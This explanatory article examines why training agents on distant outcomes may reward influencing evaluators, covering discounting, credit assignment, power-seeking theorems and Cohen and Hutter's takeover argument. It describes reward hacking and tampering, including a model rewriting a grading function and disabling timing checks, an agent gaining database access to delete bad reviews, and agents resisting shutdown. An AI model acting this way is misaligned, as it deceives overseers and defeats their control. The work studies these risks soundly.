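# Long-horizon outcome-based reinforcement learning and the incentive to influence evaluators

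## What does it mean to train an agent on distant outcomes?

Reinforcement learning is a way of training software by trial and error. The software acts, something scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the software so that high-scoring behavior becomes more frequent. In the long-horizon, outcome-based version, an AI agent works on a long task, such as writing a computer program or running a marketing campaign, and is scored only on the outcome. This lets developers specify the outcome they want without knowing how to achieve it.

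Some person or machine has to measure the outcome to score the agent. An agent with enough time and freedom could raise its score by influencing the measurement, or the people who take it, without doing the task. Some AI safety researchers argue that this becomes more likely as the gap between action and measurement grows. The strength of their argument depends partly on what "gap" means, because the word can refer to at least four different things.

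### Policies, episodes and discounting

An agent acts on an environment, which may be a game, a computer system or a conversation. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each situation. Training changes the policy to increase the reward, a number issued by an evaluator. The evaluator may be a person, a test suite, a sensor or another model.

An episode is one run of the agent in training, from its start to the last reward used to train the agent on its actions in that run. If a developer scores an advertising campaign on sales three months after launch and trains the agent on that score, the episode lasts three months, even if the agent finished its work in an afternoon.

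*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats the language model as the policy, each token (a word or a fragment of one) as an action, and a full response as an episode. For agents that run commands and read the output, a larger unit is more convenient. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines a step as ending whenever a reward arrives or the environment responds with something the policy could take into account. By that definition, a thousand-token program that the agent submits all at once is a single step.

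Training tries to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards from a given step onward, usually with later rewards counting for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, writes it as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts, and the agent is "myopic". At $\gamma = 0.99$, in Murphy's example, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17, which is a mild push toward speed.

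One can read $\gamma$ as the chance that the run continues after each step. A run that ends with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step lasts $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average, which is called the effective horizon. It is also the sum of the weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \ldots$. The effective horizon is 10 steps for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$.

A reward's weight declines gradually with distance rather than dropping to zero at the effective horizon. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward 10 steps away counts for about 0.35 of its full value, and one 100 steps away counts for about 0.00003. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 can therefore allow a reward that had almost no effect on training to shape behavior.

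Textbooks lean on discounting partly because it keeps the return finite when a run has no end. Language-model training mostly does without it. Nearly all frameworks set $\gamma = 1$, as Yang and colleagues report, since every response ends at some point. Many setups also issue a single reward at the end, so every action in the run, from first to last, has the same return. The formula for the effective horizon then gives no limit at all, and the only thing that bounds how far back a reward reaches is the start of the episode. (How training decides which of those actions deserve the credit is a problem of its own.)

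### Rewarding results and rewarding steps

An agent is asked to fix a calendar program that gets leap years wrong. It reproduces the bug, finds the faulty line, writes a patch and reports that it has finished. With an outcome reward, the developer runs tests at the end and gives 1 if they all pass and 0 if they don't. With a process reward, a reviewer scores each step separately, judging whether reproducing the bug was a sensible start, whether this is the right line to change, and whether the patch fixes the cause.

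Suppose the agent diagnoses the bug correctly but misplaces a bracket in the patch. The outcome reward is 0 for the whole run, whereas a process reward gives credit for the diagnosis and penalizes only the patch. Now suppose the agent skips the diagnosis and writes code that returns the right answer only for the dates in the tests. The outcome reward is 1, although a process reviewer who read and understood the patch would object.

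A reward given at every step can still be based on outcomes, in which case it is not a process reward in this sense. Human labels for individual steps are expensive, so some of the researchers Yang and colleagues survey replace them with automatic scores. A model completes the solution from a given step many times, and the step's score reflects how often the final answer is right.

More frequent rewards are not automatically safer. Yang and colleagues point out that each component added to a reward gives the policy another thing to exploit, so a single sparse reward is harder to game.

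### Four quantities that come apart

People often use "long-horizon" to describe any of four quantities. Task length is the amount of work a task takes, measured in steps, lines of code or hours of human labor. Feedback delay is the time between an action and the measurement that scores it. The optimization horizon is the number of later steps whose rewards training uses to reinforce a given action. Checking effort is the work needed to judge a result once it exists. In ordinary office work these four tend to rise together, but they can also vary separately, as three cases show.

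A hard mathematical proof may take months to find, but if the author writes it in a formal language, a proof-checking program can accept or reject it in very little time. The delay between an action and its result therefore depends on when the action occurs. The result comes almost immediately after the author writes the last line, but it may come months after the first idea. When the only reward comes at the end, the length of the task sets a minimum delay for the early actions.

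An agent might forecast the probability that copper will cost more a year from now. It gives one number, which cannot be scored until the year has passed and anyone can look up the price.

A business plan takes perhaps a week to write, but its results take several years to appear, and even then the plan is hard to judge. The firm may have failed because a rival cut its prices, or succeeded even though nobody followed the plan.

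| Case | Task length | Feedback delay | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Months | Almost none for the last step, months for the first | Very low |
| One-year forecast | Minutes | One year | Very low |
| Business plan | About a week | Years | High, even in hindsight |

The table has no column for the optimization horizon because it is a property of the training algorithm, not the task. A developer could train an agent on a hundred-step coding job and reinforce each command only for the reward that command earned, or reinforce the first command for the sum of all hundred rewards. Using process rewards doesn't determine the horizon, because an algorithm can sum them over a whole episode. The forecast has a delay of a year but the shortest possible optimization horizon, because there is only one action to reinforce. An argument about delays in calendar time therefore doesn't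 automatically apply to horizons measured in steps, or vice versa.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei observes that many tasks, such as Sudoku puzzles, are much easier to check than to do, while others are harder to check than to do. For example, it is easy to propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Wei argues that how easily developers can train AI on a task depends on how easily they can verify it, and one of the conditions Wei lists is that a check takes no more than a few seconds.

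That condition treats waiting and effort as the same thing. This doesn't affect Wei's point, because both slow training down, but the difference matters a good deal for influence over evaluators. The copper price is about as hard for a forecaster to manipulate whether it is checked after a year or a day, whereas an investor's opinion of a business plan is easy to sway from the start.

Developers can make checking easier by doing work in advance. Wei's example is a coding problem that comes with a broad set of test cases, so that nobody has to read the code. But tests cover only what their author thought of. *The Verification Horizon*, a paper on rewards for coding agents, argues that reliably verifying candidate solutions is now harder than writing them, because any verifier only approximates what people meant.

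### Ways to influence an evaluator

Reward hacking is possible because the reward used in training can differ from what the designer intended. An agent hacks its reward when it scores well in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. In a classic example, an agent in a boat-racing game earned points for picking up items along the course. It circled a small area, collected the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race.

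Farquhar and colleagues single out multi-step reward hacks, which need at least two steps, none of which would earn the reward alone. Training can reinforce a single-step hack even if it optimizes only for the next reward, but it reinforces a multi-step hack only if it credits the first step for what happens afterward. The number of steps a hack needs therefore affects whether a longer optimization horizon would encourage it.

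The simplest kind of hack exploits a fixed measure without changing the evaluator. The calendar agent did this when it memorized the test dates. Farquhar and colleagues describe the same kind of hack in their coding experiment, where an agent can hard-code the expected outputs one by one, and they classify it as single-step.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "reward tampering" only for inappropriate influence on the reward process itself, such as altering the measuring device. It distinguishes tampering with the rule that computes the reward from tampering with the information that the rule receives. In its hypothetical example of the second kind, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses the bug to appear to be at the destination, and stops driving.

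Farquhar and colleagues built a small grid world in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees the box go in. The agent can instead block the camera with a box first and then push both boxes into the hole, for twice the reward. In this multi-step hack, blocking the camera brings no reward of its own, only the small penalty that applies to every step.

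Tampering doesn't always take several steps, however. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report from an AI testing organization, describes how OpenAI's model o3 replaced a grading function with one that always reported success. In another task, o3 had to write a fast numerical routine. Its code found and returned the correct answer that the grader had already computed. It also disabled the synchronization that the grader relied on for timing, so the routine seemed to take almost no time. Copying the answer exploits the grader without changing it, while disabling the synchronization tampers with it. o3 could do both in one submission because its code could access the scoring program as it ran. These were tests whose scores weren't used for training, but METR takes the behavior as evidence of what earlier training had rewarded.

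An agent sometimes writes the tests used to grade its own work. In a coding experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model first writes test cases for a problem and then writes code that has to pass them. An evaluator checks whether each test is correct but not whether the tests together cover the problem. The agent can therefore write tests that are accurate but far too easy, such as a set in which every expected output is the same, and then write code that passes them without solving the problem. It doesn't have to break into anything, since writing the tests is part of its task. The hack takes two steps because the easy tests bring no extra reward until the agent writes code that exploits them.

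When the evaluator is a person, the agent can influence that person's judgment. A chatbot that agrees with what the user seems to believe may get a better rating than one that corrects the user. Farquhar and colleagues count this as single-step, since one flattering reply is enough. An agent could also build trust over many exchanges and then use that trust to influence the rating, which would take several steps.

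It can be hard to separate fooling a person from fooling an instrument. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) cites a simulated robot that was trained with human ratings to grab a ball. It learned instead to hold its claw between the camera and the ball, which looked to the raters like a grasp.

Finally, an agent can gather resources that make any of these easier. Ngo and colleagues list acquiring resources among the power-seeking behaviors they expect from advanced systems with the wrong goals. Suppose an agent runs an online shop and receives its reward at the end of the year, based on customer ratings. In January it asks for administrator access to the ratings database, giving a plausible reason. In November it deletes the bad reviews. This kind of influence always takes several steps, which may be far apart. The access brings no reward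 on the day the agent gets it, so training will reinforce the request only if it credits an action in January for the reward in December.

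## Why would distant rewards favor influencing the evaluator?

The shop agent gets no reward from its administrator access for ten months. The argument that long-horizon training favors strategies like this has five premises:

1. Reward comes from a process in the world, such as a test suite, a database or a person's judgment.
2. The agent's earlier actions can affect that process.
3. Training reinforces early actions for reward that arrives later.
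4. A longer run gives the agent more openings to influence the process, and more time for the influence to pay off.
5. Training searches for policies that earn more reward, and the search finds such strategies.

If all five conditions hold, training on long runs and distant outcomes will tend to produce agents that influence their evaluators. A developer can often check whether the reward depends on anything the agent can affect. Predicting whether training would find a way to exploit that dependence that increases reward is much harder, and most of the disagreement is about this last point.

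### Paths from an action to the reward

Even a perfect measure has to reach the agent somehow. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen, an AI safety researcher, imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. To train an agent on that number, someone would have to point a camera at the box, run the picture through text-recognition software and pass the result to the agent. The reward then depends on the camera and the software as well as the box.

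An agent can't necessarily influence every process that evaluates it. A proof checker on a separate computer, for example, may only let the agent submit a file and receive a verdict. If a developer trains a model on a fixed set of recorded runs, the model also can't change the recorded scores, though it could still learn to tamper from runs in which tampering raised the reward. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues model agents that learn while they act. They expect many of their results to carry over to training on recorded data, but don't work out the details.

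Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a method for checking whether an agent could gain by influencing a particular variable. They draw a causal influence diagram, in which one kind of node stands for the agent's decision, another for the reward it maximizes, and a third for everything else. Arrows between the nodes show what affects what. An agent has a control incentive over a variable $X$ if setting $X$ through its action could raise its expected reward. The formal test is whether, for every optimal policy,

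$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d} \mid \text{pa}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{pa}]$$

where $U$ is the total reward and "pa" is what the agent observes when it decides. $X_d$ is the value $X$ would take under an alternative action $d$, and $U_{X_d}$ is the reward if $X$ took that value while the agent's real action had all its other effects as usual. The test isolates the part of an action's effect on reward that passes through $X$.

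The paper's example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect clicks directly and also affect the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. A more emotional user may be easier to predict, so the system could gain by showing posts that stir up strong emotions. The designers could instead reward the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. The system would then still gain by choosing posts the user likes, but not by changing the user's opinions. This works only if the predictions leave out the effects of earlier posts.

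A control incentive over $X$ is possible exactly when the diagram contains a path of arrows from the decision, through $X$, to the reward. Even then, there may be no incentive, because the effect along the path could be zero. The definition also leaves out side effects. A coding agent may irritate a reviewer whose opinion doesn't affect the score, but it has no control incentive over the reviewer's mood.

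The theorem covers a single decision. One can apply it to an agent that acts many times by treating the choice of a whole policy as one decision, but a diagram with separate steps shows more. In the reward-tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues draw one with a state $S_t$, an action $A_t$ and a reward $R_t$ at each step, plus a variable $\Theta_t$ for the rule that computes the reward at that step. The first action can affect later rewards in several ways:

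- $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$, where the agent changes the world and the rule rewards the change. This is what the designer intended.
- $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$, where the agent changes the rule and the new rule pays more at once.
- $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to \Theta_3 \to R_3$, where the changed rule stays in place and pays more later.

They illustrate this with a small grid world in which an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. One square holds the reward for each diamond and another holds the reward for each rock. Stepping on either square switches its value between $-1$ and $+1$. The optimal policy is to set both values to $+1$ and then push both rocks and diamonds into the goal area. The agent receives reward at every step for whatever is in the goal area, so a detour to change the values is worth more when more steps remain.

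If training counted only the next reward, the path to $R_3$ would no longer matter, but the path to $R_2$ would, so a single-step hack would still increase the reward.

An agent can also plan far ahead without having a reason to change its reward rule. Everitt and colleagues describe agents that score every future state by the current rule, so changing the rule would not in itself raise the score they predict. In the grid world, one version of this agent collects diamonds as intended. Another version anticipates that a new rule would change its later behavior, so it protects the old one. The old rule mistakenly rewards rocks, so this agent collects rocks and avoids the user who would correct the mistake. Ordinary outcome-based training uses neither design, since it reinforces whatever reward the evaluator actually issues.

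These diagrams show only whether a path exists, so we need numbers to tell whether longer runs make the incentive stronger. *Agent Incentives* acknowledges that the method does not help to compare the strengths of incentives.

### When influence pays for itself

Suppose honest work earns 1 unit of reward per period. The agent could instead spend $k$ periods gaining influence over its evaluator, earning nothing during that time, and then earn $1+b$ per period for the same work. Over $T$ periods, honest work earns $T$ and influence earns $(T-k)(1+b)$. Influence earns more when

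$$T > \frac{k(1+b)}{b}$$

Suppose an agent earns 1 unit of reward per period for honest work, or it can spend 10 periods earning nothing while it gains influence over the evaluator, which raises its later rewards by 25%. Gaining influence yields more total reward only if the horizon is longer than 50 periods. Over 20 periods it yields 12.5 units, compared with 20 for honest work, and over 100 periods it yields 112.5, compared with 100.

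For a run with no fixed end, the discount factor $\gamma$ takes the place of the run length. Honest work is then worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, and influence is worth $\gamma^k(1+b)/(1-\gamma)$. Influence is worth more when $\gamma > (1+b)^{-1/k}$. In the example, this threshold is about 0.978, which corresponds to an effective horizon of about 45 steps.

| Gain in reward from influence | Break-even run length | Break-even discount factor |
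|---|---|---|
| 5% | 210 periods | 0.995 |
| 25% | 50 periods | 0.978 |
| 100% | 20 periods | 0.933 |

All three rows are based on the assumption that the agent earns no reward during the 10 periods it takes to acquire influence. If a run lasts 10 periods or fewer, seeking influence can't be worthwhile, however large the gain, because the agent would spend the entire run acquiring the influence.

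The same formula applies to a single reward at the end if the final score is proportional to the work done and influence inflates that score by a fixed percentage. An agent with spare time gives up less work to influence its evaluator. For example, an agent that can finish its task in 40 periods but has 60 available could spend 10 influencing its evaluator and still finish the task.

A delay alone does not favor influence in this model. If the evaluator issues every reward 100 periods late, discounting reduces the value of honest work and of influence by the same factor, $\gamma^{100}$, so their ranking doesn't change. A delay matters if the agent can use the wait to act on the evaluator, or if something it did earlier continues to affect the evaluator during the wait. The shop agent could use its database access during that time, but the copper forecaster has nothing it can influence.

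Longer runs also favor honest investments. Suppose the agent could spend 10 periods building a tool that raises its honest output by 30%, or 10 periods gaining influence that raises its reward by 25%. If it had time for only one, influence would never be the better choice. But it could do both, and if the gains multiply, building the tool and then gaining influence yields $1.625(T-20)$, against $1.3(T-10)$ for the tool alone. Doing both is therefore better in runs longer than 60 periods. In this example, the honest investment means that influence becomes worthwhile only in longer runs, but it doesn't remove the incentive.

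The calculation also assumes that influence always works, lasts to the end of the run and goes unnoticed. A longer run gives people more time to discover the influence, which could raise the break-even point or eliminate the benefit.

Feedback on the real goal becomes sparse and noisy as the horizon grows, so developers may not train on distant outcomes at all. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimize language models for human well-being, points out that well-being is slow to appear and hard to observe at scale. Developers therefore substitute measures that give frequent feedback, such as engagement or helpfulness. This may produce a chatbot that keeps people talking by agreeing with them. That is a serious fault, but it comes from optimizing short-term rewards, so it is not evidence that training on distant rewards encourages long-term schemes to influence the evaluator.

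### More steps, more openings

An agent can't influence its evaluator until it has an opportunity, such as a misconfigured permission or a reviewer who asks for its advice. If each step has a 0.5% chance of presenting an opportunity, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in $n$ steps is $1 - 0.995^n$. That is 4.9% over 10 steps, 39% over 100 and 91.8% over 500.

The independence assumption matters a lot. If instead one test environment in 200 has a faulty permission, visible from the first step, and the others have none, the chance of an opening is 0.5% however long the run lasts. Real environments probably lie between these two cases, since a longer task tends to expose an agent to more files, tools and people, but many of its steps use the same ones.

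An opening near the end of a run may also come too late to be useful. With the earlier numbers, influencing the evaluator is worthwhile only if more than 50 periods remain, so the probability of a useful opening is zero in a run of 50 periods or fewer. In a run of 60 periods, the opening has to come in the first 10, which has a probability of 4.9%. The probability rises to 22% in a run of 100 periods and about 90% in a run of 500.

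Short runs can still produce many openings in total. If a developer trains on 100,000 runs of 10 steps each, about 4,900 of those runs will contain at least one opening. The model would therefore have plenty of chances to find a hack that is rewarded immediately, but not one that takes a long time to produce a reward.

Researchers have only begun to study this in language models. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that hacking becomes more pronounced in long agentic tasks, where a model can exploit the reward through several intermediate actions, but leaves the question to future work.

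### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives a stronger version of the argument, in which the agent has to learn what its reward depends on. In the magic-box example, past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw, so everything the agent has observed fits either hypothesis about which number determines its reward.

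Writing in The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter describe how the agent could test whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera sees. It puts a piece of paper with a different number between the camera and the box. The reward follows the number on the paper, so the agent rules out that reward depends on the box. From then on, the way to get more reward is to control what the camera sees.

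The argument rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent can come up with hypotheses about how its environment works at least as well as a person can.
2. It acts rationally under uncertainty, and gathers information when the benefit exceeds the cost.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that reward depends on the camera.
4. It can test that hypothesis cheaply.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably do it.
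6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win.

From these assumptions, Cohen and Hutter conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably take control of its reward and then devote ever more energy to protecting the camera from every threat, including people, and that humanity would not survive the competition for energy. Their claim is about agents that meet the assumptions, and they discuss designs that might avoid those assumptions, including agents that look only a short way ahead.

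A longer run gives the agent more reason to experiment. If testing the camera means giving up one period's reward, the agent loses 10% of the reward available in a 10-period run but only 0.2% in a 500-period run. It also has longer to use what it learns. This part of the argument requires the agent to have many rewards still ahead of it, but those rewards don't have to arrive late.

The assumption about bias is less plausible for some agents than others. For a program trained only on simulated chessboards, "reward comes from winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than one about the computer that records the wins. An agent that maintains servers already needs a detailed model of computers, and extending that model to the machine that scores the agent is a small step. The argument also applies only to agents that keep learning from reward as they act. Developers can stop training a model before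 they release it, after which it gets no more reward to learn from.

Cohen applies the same reasoning to evaluators that are AI systems. One proposal is to have slightly weaker models oversee stronger ones, in a chain that ends with people. In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, a research and advocacy organization, Cohen argues that this won't keep reinforcement learners under control. An agent that seized the reward system could also set its overseers' rewards to the maximum, which is more than people could offer them. The objection is weaker for overseers that imitate people, since nobody trained them to maximize a reward.

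In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues extend the concern from reinforcement learning to "long-term planning agents", which are algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer those they expect to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. An agent that maximizes reward and expects people to withhold it at some point has a strong incentive to take those people out of the loop if it can. Cohen and colleagues argue that other long-term planners also have an incentive to thwart human control.

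The article's main proposal is to ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and to have governments strictly control the resources needed to build them. It proposes a ban rather than testing because tests are unlikely to reveal the problem. A realistic test would give the agent a real chance to escape, while a capable agent may recognize an artificial test and behave well until it is over.

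In the Center for AI Policy interview, Cohen accepts that the definition covers some agents that would be harmless or even very beneficial. Cohen still favors banning them, arguing that nobody yet knows how to tell them apart from the dangerous ones, but would relax the rules as the science improves. The definition depends on what an agent is designed to do, not on a set number of steps or months. It could therefore cover a program that makes a ten-year plan in one second and exclude a narrow forecaster whose only score arrives after ten years.

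### The power-seeking theorem

Cohen's argument is about control over reward. A separate line of work asks whether agents with many different goals would benefit from keeping their options open. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study agents in environments with a finite number of states, where a reward function gives each state a value. They define the power of a state $s$ as

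$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

where $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest return an agent could get starting from $s$ under the reward function $R$. The formula averages this over many reward functions. It subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in that state and has no control over that reward, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A state has high power if an agent starting there could do well at many different goals.

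According to the theorem, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open. "Most" here means that if you shuffle any reward function's values among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting functions favor the action with more options as favor the alternative.

A simple example shows the effect of the discount factor. An agent stands at a fork. The left corridor leads to a switch that turns the agent off permanently. The right corridor leads to three rooms, and the agent can pick one and stay there. Every state, including each corridor and being off, gets an independent random reward from the same distribution. At $\gamma = 0$ the agent compares only the two corridors, so left and right are equally likely to be optimal. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, only the final states matter. Three of the four are on the right,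 so going right is optimal with probability 3/4. With 99 rooms on the right, the probability would be 99%.

In this example, the right side contains a complete copy of the left side, including the corridor. Turner and colleagues prove that in environments with this kind of symmetry, the tendency toward more options holds at any discount factor between 0 and 1. Few environments are this regular, and their more widely applicable results concern the limit $\gamma = 1$, where the agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future. In that limit, most reward functions favor avoiding shutdown, because an agent that has shut down can't reach any other state. For example, if Pac-Man kept its rules but had its scoring replaced with an arbitrary reward function, staying alive would usually be better than dying immediately.

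Power changes continuously with $\gamma$, so an action that gains strictly more power than another at $\gamma = 1$ also does so at values close enough to 1. A smaller discount factor can change which actions count as power-seeking, but it doesn't necessarily remove power-seeking. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that agents with a low discount factor may tend to accumulate short-term power, while those with a high discount factor may tend to accumulate long-term power.

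This theorem takes the reward function as fixed and does not include an evaluator. To apply it to influence over evaluators, one has to assume that access to an evaluator, or protection from being switched off, is a form of power that the agent could use in its environment. That assumption is plausible for the shop agent's administrator access. The theorem also describes what holds for most shuffles of a reward function, but developers choose reward functions deliberately, so it doesn't give the probability that a developer will choose one that rewards power-seeking.

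Even when power is useful for most goals, that fact may not help predict what an agent will do. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that in many situations the agent's options can't be ranked by any relevant notion of power, so the usefulness of power doesn't predict which one the agent will choose. The paper suggests that predictions should be better for agents that have a chance to acquire absolute or nearly absolute power.

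### Optimal policies and trained networks

The break-even calculation and the power-seeking theorem describe what would earn the most reward, but they don't show that a trained neural network will do it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, though they expect their main conclusions to generalize. Experiments are also needed to determine whether trained models pursue reward at all.

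In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) reply that a decision-making procedure doesn't have to be optimal, only "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing its settings can redirect it to different outcomes. If many more outcomes require staying active than require shutting down, most settings will make the procedure stay active, even if it chooses imperfectly. The result covers a range of procedures, including ones that learn from experience.

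This answers part of the objection by removing the need for a perfect agent, but it is still a result about most settings, and training produces one particular network. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) tries to narrow that gap by considering an agent that first encounters the option of shutdown after training. Its training rewards never covered that situation, so many goals fit them equally well. If one of these goals favors shutdown, swapping the value of being shut down with the value of a state the agent can return to repeatedly produces another goal that fits the training data just as well. With a high enough discount factor, the new goal favors staying active, because the agent can collect the reward again and again. The conclusion also depends on other assumptions, so it suggests that power-seeking is more likely without showing that any given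 model will do it.

Ngo and colleagues suggest that training might reinforce the wrong goals without ever rewarding visible misconduct. A policy that behaves well only because it expects supervisors to penalize bad behavior still earns high reward, so training strengthens whatever goals led it to behave that way. This could also happen on short tasks, but only if the model understands its supervision.

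A more practical difficulty is that training can reinforce only what the agent tries. Suppose a hack needs ten specific actions in a row, and at each step the agent has a 1% chance of picking the right one. It would succeed by accident about once in $10^{20}$ runs, so training would never get the chance to reinforce it. If the chance were 50% at each step, it would succeed about once in 1,000 runs, which is often enough to be reinforced. A long run therefore makes an elaborate hack more worthwhile, but the more steps the hack needs, the harder it is to discover.

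The difficulty is smaller for a language model that can reason about its task, because it may already know how test suites and permissions work. It could plan all ten actions and carry them out on the first attempt. But an agent may not need to understand its evaluator. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues leave open whether tampering requires advanced causal reasoning, and note that competence often comes before comprehension. An agent could also learn a long hack gradually if some of its parts earned a little reward on their own.

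Developers can interrupt this process by fixing the evaluator when they notice a hack. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that each fix also changes what the policy learns from. The policy may then exploit a different weakness or hide its use of the same one, especially if the evaluator is less capable than the policy. Repeated fixes could therefore remove the obvious hacks and leave the ones that are hardest to see.

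Even after an agent succeeds with a hack that takes many steps, training still has to credit the right one. The shop agent takes thousands of actions before it gets a reward, and most of them are unrelated to the deleted reviews.

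## How does one final reward teach a long series of actions?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions in a run deserve credit for the reward that followed. The most common algorithms for training language models give every action in a run the same credit, so useful actions are reinforced more than the rest only on average over many runs.

### From a final reward to an update

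Let $\theta$ stand for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A run $\tau$ consists of states $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ and actions $a_1, \ldots, a_T$, and its probability is

$$P_\theta(\tau) = p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy's probability of choosing an action and $p$ describes how the environment starts and responds. If the evaluator issues one reward $R(\tau)$ at the end, training should change $\theta$ to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)=\sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)R(\tau)$.

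The gradient of $J$ is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises $J$ fastest. Since $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they don't depend on $\theta$. Each remaining term is the change in the weights that would make one action more likely, and the same $R(\tau)$ multiplies all of them.

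REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, estimates this average from sampled runs. Implementations usually multiply by $R(\tau)-b$ instead of $R(\tau)$, where $b$ is a baseline such as the average reward. Subtracting the baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their expected value. With pass/fail rewards, the update then pushes the probability of every action up in a passing run and down in a failing one.

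Because the environment's terms drop out, the algorithm needs no model of how actions lead to reward. This makes it easy to apply to almost any task, but it also means reward the agent gained by influencing the evaluator counts as much as reward it gained by doing the task.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, gets its baseline by running the agent several times on the same task. The credit for run $i$, called its advantage, is

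$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

*Token Hidden Reward* (2025) notes that this value is the same for every token in a response. If 2 runs out of 8 pass, every token in the passing runs gets an advantage of +1.73 and every token in the failing runs gets −0.58. If only 1 run passes, its tokens get +2.65. The update therefore reinforces every action in a passing run more strongly when fewer runs pass. If all 8 runs pass or all 8 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

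Even when every token gets the same credit, some tokens' probabilities change more than others. A token that the model was already almost certain to produce can't become much more likely, and GRPO also limits how far one update can move any token's probability.

Over many runs, an action that doesn't affect the outcome appears about as often in passing runs as in failing ones, so its updates cancel. An action that helps appears more often in passing runs, so its probability rises. When few runs have passed, the updates cancel poorly. Suppose an agent has 1,000 habits that don't affect the outcome, each appearing independently in 30% of its runs. If only three runs have passed, about 27 habits will have appeared in all three by chance.

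### Noise grows with length

*Agentic ESOpt* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple explanation of why longer runs make the update noisier. The update multiplies one reward by a sum of $H$ terms, one for each of the agent's turns. If the terms are roughly uncorrelated and no single action has much effect on the reward, the variance of the sum is about $H$ times the variance of one term. The update from a 1,000-turn run then has about ten times the variance of the update from a 100-turn run, although the effect of any particular action is no larger.

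Ordinary reinforcement learning can reduce this noise by ignoring rewards that arrived before an action, since the action can't have caused them. With a single reward at the end, there are no earlier rewards to ignore.

A pass/fail result carries at most one bit of information, and a full bit only when passing and failing are equally likely. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, cites a software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per run. The final result gives training at most one bit per run for working out which of those tokens mattered. In Zhang's example, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it.

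### When honest success is rare

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, mistakes are independent, and a single mistake ruins the run. It then completes 100 steps with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, and 1,000 steps with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about 4 in 100,000. A failed run at that length provides almost no information, because nearly every run fails.

Suppose that in 1 of every 1,000 runs the agent happens to find a shortcut, such as overwriting the file that holds the test results, and that the shortcut works for tasks of any length. Then 1,000 runs per million earn the reward through the shortcut.

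| Steps in the task | Honest successes per million runs, at 99% per step | At 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 366,000 | 905,000 |
| 500 | 6,570 | 606,000 |
| 1,000 | 43 | 368,000 |

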